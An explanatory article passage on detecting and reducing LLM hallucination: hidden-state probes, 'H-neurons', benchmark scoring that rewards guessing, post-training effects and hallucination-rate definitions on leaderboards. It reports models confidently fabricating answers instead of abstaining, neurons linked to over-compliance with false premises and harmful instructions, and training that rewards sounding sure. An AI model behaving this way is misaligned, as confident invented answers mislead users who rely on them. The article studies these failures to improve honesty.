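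| Method | Mistral 7B (chat version) | Llama 3 8B (chat version) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's lowest score for any token in the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe at the end of the question does well even though the model hasn't written anything yet. This is the best evidence in the table for a sign of missing knowledge rather than of something odd in the finished answer. For Llama, though, the best probe beats the model's own output scores by only 0.04, so much of what it detects is already available from those scores. Ferrando and colleagues got an AUC of 0.73 from a single feature in a small Gemma chat model, also read before the answer began. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on statements that something is undisclosed or still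 under investigation.

Hallucinations are harder to detect in long replies, because true and invented details are mixed together. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score each token for hallucination as the model writes it. For training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation in thousands of replies and label the ones it couldn't support. On replies from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, scored 0.71.

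Even a probe with an AUC of 0.90 can give more false warnings than correct ones. With the threshold set so that the better probe wrongly flags 10% of the real details, it catches 72% of the invented ones. If 100 of the 1,000 details in a set of replies were invented, the probe would flag 72 invented details and 90 real ones. Obeso and colleagues also had the model decline to answer a short factual question whenever the probe's score got too high. They found that the model lost about half of its correct answers when errors were cut meaningfully, which they consider impractical.

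Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels used to score the probe, which limit how accurate any probe can appear. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labeling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the details left unchanged.

A probe can also detect invented details in text that its model didn't write, which makes its signal harder to interpret. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's text through a second model, the second model's probe usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower in AUC than it did on its own model's text. Since the probe has no access to the writer's hidden states, it must be detecting how the second model processes the text, not whether the writer knew the answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) offers an explanation based on tests of 12 models. The signal sometimes depends on information that flows from the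 question and sometimes comes from the generated answer itself. A signal that comes from the answer may be useful for catching errors, but it isn't evidence that the model had any sign of trouble before it wrote the answer.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

A model's neurons are individual units within its layers, and even a small model has hundreds of thousands of them. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, tested whether a few of these can predict hallucination. They asked a model each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. Then they trained a probe to predict hallucination from these shares, penalizing every weight so that most fell to zero. They named the neurons with positive weights H-neurons, for "hallucination".

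In six models, at most 35 of every 100,000 neurons passed this test. Probes that used only these neurons correctly classified 70–84% of new trivia answers as right or wrong, against 50% by chance. They also did fairly well on biomedical questions (66–76%) and, for most models, on questions about things that don't exist, such as the maker of a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Llama 3.3 70B scored 97% on those, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 43%, below chance. Equally small sets of random neurons scored 56–68% on trivia, so some of the signal is spread widely through the model.

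Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the exercise on two small Gemma 3 models, and the predictions held up. A probe on Gemma 3 4B reached an AUC of 0.81 on trivia using nine of 348,160 neurons, and 0.97 on biomedical questions using eight. Its AUC was only 0.63 on questions that people had typed into a search engine.

These particular neurons turned out not to be special. Of 22 neurons chosen in three experiments on Gemma 3 4B, 19 were strongly correlated with others that the method had not chosen. When the researchers resampled the data and repeated the selection, they often got different neurons. This is a known weakness of the penalty, which keeps a few neurons more or less arbitrarily when many carry much the same information. Gao and colleagues' method is a good way to build a small detector, but it doesn't locate a place in the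 model where hallucination happens.

### Does the model use the signal?

A probe learns from labeled examples that the model never receives, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the same information. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as steering. The steering experiments on Claude and Gemma are good evidence that recognition features affect whether a chatbot declines to answer.

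Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on the H-neurons, multiplying their activity by factors from zero to three. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), to follow misleading text in the prompt, to abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and to comply with harmful instructions. Some models, however, became less compliant at certain settings. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when it is false or unsafe. That fits the idea that models decline by default unless other activity overrides this. They also found that the same neurons predicted errors in the base versions of the models, and that post-training had barely changed them.

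In the replication by Cavus and colleagues, silencing the neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered trivia accuracy only slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If the neurons caused hallucinations, we might expect silencing them to raise accuracy, or at least not lower it. Accuracy may have dropped because the scoring counted refusals as wrong, or because the intervention damaged the model in general, which the researchers did not test. Gao and colleagues themselves say that turning the neurons up or down is not an effective way to control hallucination.

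Other evidence suggests that models leave much of the available information unused. Orgad and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer each question 30 times and used a probe to choose the most promising answer. This made little difference on trivia questions that the model usually got right. In some groups of questions where the model did not favor the right answer, the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The hidden states contained the information needed to pick the right answer, but the model's ordinary way of choosing words did not use it. Orgad and colleagues suggest this happens because training rewards likely tokens, and the most likely token isn't always the true one.

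### Signals that don't carry over

If there were one general signal of falsehood, a probe trained on trivia should also catch mistakes in arithmetic or law. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten sets of questions and tested each probe on the other nine. Most scored above 0.5, which is better than chance, but the transferred probes rarely beat the model's output scores, which need no training. They transferred best between tasks that require similar skills, for example from trivia to questions about film roles. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes generally fail on new tasks. The exceptions tended to be pairs of tasks for which separately trained probes used some of the same parts of the hidden state.

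Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested H-neurons in the same way, with five small models and six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code. Probes had an average AUC of 0.78 in the domain they were trained on and 0.56 in other domains, a large drop that occurred in every model. However, the domains differ in task as well as subject. The finance task is to label the mood of a sentence, and the code task is to spot security flaws, where even probes trained on that task did badly (0.59). Many people would not call a mistake on either task a hallucination. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the change of task rather than subject.

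Results from plain factual questions are more encouraging. Cavus and colleagues found that a probe trained on trivia reached an AUC of 0.87 on biomedical questions, though one trained on biomedical questions reached only 0.63 on trivia. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on a broad mix of topics, including biographies, legal cases and citations. These probes performed no worse on medical conversations and still scored 0.86 to 0.88 on mathematics problems.

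Probes may need broad training data to work across domains. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. Probes trained on one of five types of truth also worked well on the others, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another type of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it ranked them mostly backwards. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. A common signal can therefore exist even when a narrowly trained probe fails to detect it. Developers need labeled examples from each domain to find that signal, but users ask about subjects that nobody thought to include.

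Even within one subject, the signal can depend on how the text is worded and who wrote it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rephrased true and false statements without changing their meaning, so that they looked less and less like training text. It concludes that the signals of truth in four families of models rely on superficial resemblance to familiar text. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues note that many earlier studies used artificial lists of statements. Their more realistic test only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and probes still had trouble with text that a model had written itself.

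Nearly all of these experiments use models with public weights, most of them small by current standards. Only the companies that run the leading commercial chatbots can check whether their models behave the same way.

### Mistakes that look like knowledge

Errors are hardest to detect when the model has learned a strong but wrong association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of wrong answer. Asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, a model may say Portland, a guess unrelated to her. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may say Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but he lived and worked in Chicago for years, and his name and the city's often appear together in the training text.

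When a model correctly recalls a fact about a person, its early layers assemble information about the person, its middle layers pass that information to the point where the answer will appear, and its upper layers extract the answer. The same steps produce the wrong answer "Chicago" to a question about Obama. They retrieve a city strongly linked to him, but no step checks whether the link is the one the question asked about. On this account, the hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something, and the model recalls a wrong association in the same way as a right one.

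To test this, Cheang and colleagues collected about 12,000 factual questions and blocked the flow of information from the person or thing in each question to the answer. They classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination, like Chicago, if blocking changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated, like Portland, if it did not. Standard detection methods on Llama 3 8B scored AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on the unassociated errors but 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated ones.

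This result is partly circular, because the researchers defined associated errors by their resemblance to correct recall. They acknowledge this and report a separate check, in which corrupting the hidden states at the name, or at the last token before the answer, also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways. Orgad and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. Their probes could readily identify questions to which a model gave more than ten different answers (AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90), but were much worse at identifying those to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). Comparing repeated answers doesn't help with these either, because the answers agree.

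Associated errors, the kind that detectors tend to miss, made up only about one in six of Llama 3 8B's errors in Cheang and colleagues' data, but they were more common for popular subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most viewed subjects, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so roughly three in ten errors were associated. A warning system built on these signals would therefore work less well for famous names than for obscure ones, even though users have less reason to be suspicious of answers about famous names.

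The overlap also limits how well models can be trained to decline questions. Cheang and colleagues trained models to decline the questions they had got wrong and still answer those they had got right. After training, the models declined 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated errors. The hidden states behind associated errors were too similar to those behind correct answers for training to separate the two.

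## Why does later training not teach models to say "I don't know"?

Many models carry internal signals that could help them decline questions they are likely to get wrong, and developers could in principle use post-training to teach them to do so. Yet o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, answered nearly every SimpleQA question and got most of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the way developers test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a developer who picks models by their scores will tend to pick ones that guess. Some training methods also directly encourage guessing.

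### Why guessing scores better

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions with four choices each, and knows the answers to 600. It scores 600 if it abstains on the rest, and about 700 if it guesses at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test that gives zero points for both wrong answers and abstentions, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. Some reply must be correct, and there are finitely many plausible replies, so at least one of them has some chance of being correct. Giving that reply therefore earns more on average than abstaining.

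The proof doesn't show how much guessing raises a model's score. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so a model would have to invent hundreds of birthdays, on average, to gain one point. The incentive to guess is therefore weakest for the facts a model knows least about, and grows when the model can narrow the options, for instance to a decade or a handful of names.

Some exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. OpenAI's preprint lists several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

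$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is positive only when $p > L/(1+L)$. An examiner who wants people to answer only when they are more than $t$ confident should therefore set the penalty at

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For a threshold of $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint gives 2 for this case, but its formula yields 3.) A model that is 60% confident would earn $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence it would earn $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$, so it should answer. The examiner can get the same decisions without deductions by giving 0.75 points for an abstention, because answering then earns more on average only when the model is more than 75% confident.

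A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer gives the net score, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Under this score, answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence is above 50%. No single threshold suits every use. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without quantifying the differences.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which each test question states how errors and abstentions will be scored. Without this information, a model has to apply one level of caution to every test. If it abstains often, it scores lower on tests that measure only accuracy, and if it seldom abstains, it scores lower on tests that penalize errors heavily. When the question states the penalty, a single model can do well on both kinds of test by adjusting how often it abstains.

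### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams), several sets of mathematics problems, SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from dozens of fields).

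The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with invented facts. Automatic graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which can reward bluffing.

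Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which doesn't measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, describes an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and doesn't attempt those it is unsure about. But developers often quote only the share of correct answers, as Google did when it announced Gemini 3.

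The survey is small, and one of its four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Abstention is also irrelevant to some of the ten benchmarks. One IFEval task, for example, is to write a long summary without commas, and a model has little reason to answer that with "I don't know". Some less prominent tests do reward abstention, including one with a question about whether a Christian or a Muslim probably planted a bomb when the only evidence is that both ran away. But the survey is good evidence that admitting ignorance earned no credit in the scores developers advertised in 2025.

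Adding a hallucination test to the existing tests may not change much. OpenAI's preprint contrasts hallucination with the habit of starting replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit with one dedicated test because dropping the word doesn't lower any other score, whereas abstaining more often lowers nearly all of them.

### What happens when the test states its scoring

GPT-5-mini, which abstains much more often than o4-mini, shows how much abstaining can affect accuracy. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning scoring and then with an instruction to always make a best guess. Their figures differ somewhat from those OpenAI published earlier.

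| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini when the models aren't told how they will be scored, but less accurate when both have to guess. GPT-5-mini scored lower in the first run because it guessed less often, not because it lacked knowledge.

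The same figures suggest that the caution was sensible. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer about 62 more questions in every hundred, but it got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were correct. Its accuracy score still rose, because the 56 or so additional errors do not lower it.

The main experiment, which Kalai and colleagues ran in February 2026, tested whether a developer looking at scores would adopt a method that reduces hallucination. It used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know". The next table shows the results for questions that didn't mention scoring.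 The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct, unaided | Correct, with check | Wrong, unaided | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude, which already abstained more than the others. It also removed some correct answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

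Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring to each question. They offered partial credit for abstaining, at levels equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error, or thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The scores for the two lower penalties, in points per hundred questions, were:

| Model | Penalty 0, unaided | Penalty 0, with check | Penalty 1, unaided | Penalty 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
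| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

The check now improved every model's score, and also did so at the two higher penalties. Stating the penalty also helped the models without the check. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 to answers from the first run, where the models hadn't known about it, Grok 4 scored 2 and GPT-5 scored 5. When the question stated the penalty, they scored 22 and 18.

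The gains at penalty 0 are less impressive than they look. Abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalized, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with having the model pick the better of its two answers. That procedure reduces errors only by getting more answers right, and we would expect a second attempt to help a little. At a penalty of 1, the original check improved every model's score even when the questions didn't mention scoring (from 43 to 52 for Gemini, for example), so penalizing errors was enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty made it possible to test accuracy and caution separately.

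At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. A model that answered only when it had a better than 75% chance of being right would have averaged above 75%. The models must therefore have overestimated their chances or failed to apply the rule. Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, so they did respond to the rule to some extent.

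### Does a model apply the threshold?

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these explanations using small models with public weights. The main test covered 12 versions of four models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) from three stages of post-training. Moon gave each version short factual questions along with the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues had used.

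With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line asking for "only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%. The models were responding to the mention of abstaining and not to the penalty for an error, since changing the threshold made almost no difference. With the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

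In another test, Moon gave the models the probability directly. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If that chance was 80%, for example, the model should answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this task, but the threshold still hardly affected their decisions about ordinary questions.

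Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in some conditions. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a realistic probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. A 50% threshold released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models decided for themselves with the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7% of the questions. But when Moon set up the conversion on one collection of questions and used it on a harder one, the 75% threshold let through so many errors that abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

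Moon also trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds, using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected this, at least in a single run. Both versions of the model answered few questions at a threshold of 75%, but they answered more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. They had learned to abstain in prompts that closely resembled the training examples.

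These models are much smaller than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested, and at least one larger model, OLMo 2 32B, scored well above zero at a threshold of 75%. The results still complicate the incentive argument. Rewarding caution gives developers a reason to teach models to say "I don't know", but a model also needs a usable estimate of its own accuracy and has to act on it.

### How training encourages guessing

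Leaderboards influence models through the choices developers make, while post-training changes the weights directly. Each main stage of post-training can make a model guess more.

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to hallucinate even when the example replies are accurate. Suppose an example gives the correct birthday of someone the model knows nothing about. The model can't work out the date, so it may learn to name a date when it has no information. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied how many of a model's fine-tuning examples contained facts it didn't already know. The model learned those examples more slowly than the others, and as it learned them it hallucinated more about facts it had known before. This may be why hallucination can fall early in fine-tuning and rise later, a pattern OpenAI's preprint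 notes in citing the experiment. Stopping fine-tuning early helps. Replacing the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know" might also help, but the developer would first have to find out which facts that model lacks.

Preference training adds a bias toward confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues found that reward models tended to give higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, regardless of the replies' quality. A chatbot trained with such a reward model can raise its score by sounding sure. People comparing two replies may also prefer a definite answer to an admission of ignorance, particularly if they don't check the facts.

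Moon measured a related change in the probabilities models assign to multiple-choice answers. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, overconfidence rose in all four model families, by about 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy stayed almost the same. In 2023, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 also lost some of its calibration during reinforcement learning.

Preference training seems to have made the models' probabilities more extreme without destroying the information about which answers were more likely to be right. When Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single temperature setting, most of the difference between the two stages disappeared. But rescaling helps users only if the chatbot reports the rescaled probability or declines to answer when it is low.

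Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks comes closest to the exam that Kalai and colleagues describe. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that a common version of this training gives zero reward to any reply that doesn't contain the right number. The model writes several replies to the same problem, and training makes each reply more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. Suppose that out of ten replies, two are right, seven are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.2, so training strengthens the two right replies and weakens "I don't know" exactly as much as each wrong answer. If all ten replies earn nothing, they all equal the average and training favors none of them. This training therefore makes abstention less likely on problems the model can sometimes solve, and no more likely on problems it never solves.

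Two of OpenAI's reasoning models seemed to show the result in April 2025. According to the company's system card (the safety report it publishes with a model), o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, an OpenAI test about public figures, and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older reasoning model o1. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more right ones as well as more wrong ones. The scores support this for o3, which answered 59% of the questions correctly compared with 47% for o1, but not for o4-mini, which answered only 36% correctly. o4-mini is a smaller model and probably learned fewer facts, but it still gave answers instead of saying "I don't know."

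The rise didn't last. OpenAI says GPT-5, released that August, hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. GPT-5-mini, the small reasoning model in that family, abstains far more than o4-mini did, so models trained to reason can differ widely in how often they abstain. Reasoning alone also can't explain why o3 and o4-mini did worse than o1, because all three were reasoning models.

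### How much do leaderboards explain?

According to the incentive argument, developers choose models and training methods by their test scores, and those choices make models guess. Experiments support the second claim by showing that what developers reward in training affects how often a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a similar scheme that deducts points for errors.

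The first step is harder to check. Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models or study how companies decide what to release. Their experiment shows which method a developer would adopt if it cared only about accuracy. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". No one has published an estimate of the share of hallucinations due to leaderboards, which would require knowing what a company would have built if the popular tests had scored abstentions differently. Three of the article's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, as they disclose, and an explanation based on shared leaderboards is convenient for any single developer. This is a reason to want evidence from outside the companies, though it doesn't make the explanation wrong.

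The strongest evidence against a large role for leaderboards is that some developers have trained models to abstain. In the February 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered when the instructions didn't mention scoring, while Gemini 3 Pro left about 1% unanswered. Anthropic and Google faced the same public benchmarks. When the instructions told the models to guess, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, and GPT-5-mini's rose by about 6 points. Anthropic and OpenAI released these models even though abstaining lowered their accuracy, so accuracy scores can't have been decisive.

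A defender of the incentive argument could reply that the incentives had started to change. Anthropic was reporting net scores by early 2026, and OpenAI had published its criticism of accuracy scoring a month after releasing GPT-5. Companies also have other reasons to avoid errors, such as customer complaints. The public record doesn't show whether new scoring methods made models more cautious or whether companies that already wanted cautious models began publishing scores on which those models did well. In either case, accuracy scoring discourages developers from training models to abstain but doesn't prevent them from doing so.

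A high abstention rate also does not reliably show that a model judges its own knowledge well. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, and 57% of the answers it gave were wrong. Even with only one point deducted per error and one awarded per correct answer, its net score was about −5 per 100 questions, so it would have done better to abstain on everything.

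## How often do current models fabricate?

Researchers have published hallucination rates of about 1% and about 65% for models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The low figure comes from LongFact, a test that requires long answers on well-documented topics. The high one comes from *HalluHard* by Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), which requires cited claims about law, research, medicine and computer code. The models had no web search in either test. Both figures are valid, because a hallucination rate depends on what people ask, what the grader counts as an error and what the researcher divides the errors by.

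Most tests count all wrong answers, because a grader can rarely tell whether a model invented a date or learned a wrong one. These tests therefore measure hallucination in general, but on questions about dates, names and numbers, that is close to measuring fabrication.

### One model, three rates

The test with the most current scores is AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), run by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. An automated program writes the questions from authoritative sources in 42 topics, such as taxation and programming languages. Models answer from memory, without the web. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident and told that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

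Another model then grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. If a model gives $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers and abstains $a$ times, there are three ways to state how often it is wrong:

$$\text{of all questions: } \frac{i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{of attempts: } \frac{i}{c+p+i} \qquad \text{of questions not answered correctly: } \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

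Artificial Analysis defines "hallucination rate" as how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, when it doesn't give the correct one.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. If we ignore partially correct answers, it attempted about 91 questions in every hundred, and 13% of those attempts were wrong. It failed to answer 21 in every hundred correctly, and gave wrong answers to 12 of those 21, which makes 57%. (Because Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

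So the same set of answers gives a rate of 12%, 13% or 57%. The 13% is the relevant rate for someone deciding whether to believe an answer from Fable 5.2. The 57% describes how the model behaves when it lacks the fact, and is little help in estimating how often it lacks it.

People sometimes mistake the hallucination rate for a share of all answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article about the company's tests, describes it that way, but reports an 88% hallucination rate alongside 54% accuracy. These can't both be shares of all the model's answers, because they total more than 100%.

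The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 were easy to misread in the same way. It had the highest accuracy at the time on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions, not 86%. The table compares it with Fable 5.2 and two models from the test's launch in November 2025. The columns for all questions and for attempts are calculated from published scores. The attempts column ignores partially correct answers, so its figures are slightly too high.

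| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Grok 4 (November 2025) | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at launch, by the company's definition. Its rate was low because it attempted only about four questions in ten. More than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Fable 5.2's rate in the last column is twice as high, but its answers are far more likely to be right.

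### Which model is the most reliable?

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate in early December 2026. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered only 4% wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. Whatever its accuracy, that means at most four or five wrong answers per hundred questions overall, compared with about 12 for Fable 5.2.

Gemini 4 Carbon must also have given fewer right answers than Fable 5.2. The three highest net scores on the leaderboard were 67, 65 and 64, all for versions of Fable 5.2 set to different levels of effort. Because Gemini 4 Carbon made so few errors and still missed the top three, its accuracy can't have been above about 66%, at least 13 points below Fable 5.2's.

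Either model could therefore be called the most reliable, depending on how serious a wrong answer is. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy were 50%, with about 2 wrong answers per hundred questions. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses $L$ points, Gemini scores $50 - 2L$ and Fable 5.2 scores $79 - 12L$, so Fable 5.2 scores higher when $L$ is below 2.9. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 74%, so a person who accepts answers with a 70% chance of being right should choose Fable 5.2, and one who insists on 90% should choose Gemini.

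A model can have a low rate without knowing much. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%.

Under the company's definition, a model's hallucination rate can also rise when it gets more questions right. If Fable 5.2 replaced one abstention per hundred questions with a right answer, its wrong answers would make up 12 of 20 misses instead of 12 of 21, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and hallucination rate a weight of 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the extra right answer would slightly lower Fable 5.2's index. The net score is the better single number because it doesn't have this problem.

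### What the October 2026 revision changed

Scores from before October 2026 are not comparable with those above. That month, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. The revised test has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, and most models score lower on it.

The revision affects the three rates differently. Per hundred questions, a model like GPT-5.5 gives 57 right answers and 37 wrong ones, and abstains on 6. If 20 of the questions it got right are removed, its accuracy falls from 57% to 46%. Its wrong answers rise from 37% to 46% of all questions, and from 39% to 50% of attempts. Its net score falls from 20 to 0. But wrong answers still make up 37 of the 43 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 86%. A model's hallucination rate by the company's definition is therefore fairly stable when easy questions are added or removed,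 while the other measures depend as much on the questions as on the model.

Shortly before the revision, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's ranking on net score, with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy, with 67%. Since the harder test lowers most scores, the rise in accuracy from 67% to 79% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 probably understates the improvement. When the test began in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8.

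The progress doesn't seem to come from developers training on the test, although they could in theory have done so because the company published some of the questions. Across the 86 models the company scored when it introduced the revision, net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Recall with and without a search engine

SimpleQA still measures recall and willingness to abstain, but it no longer distinguishes between good models that can search the web. Fan and colleagues note that, with search, GPT-4o reached 90% accuracy and GPT-5-thinking 95.1%. About 3% of the questions probably contain mistakes, so a perfect model would score around 97%.

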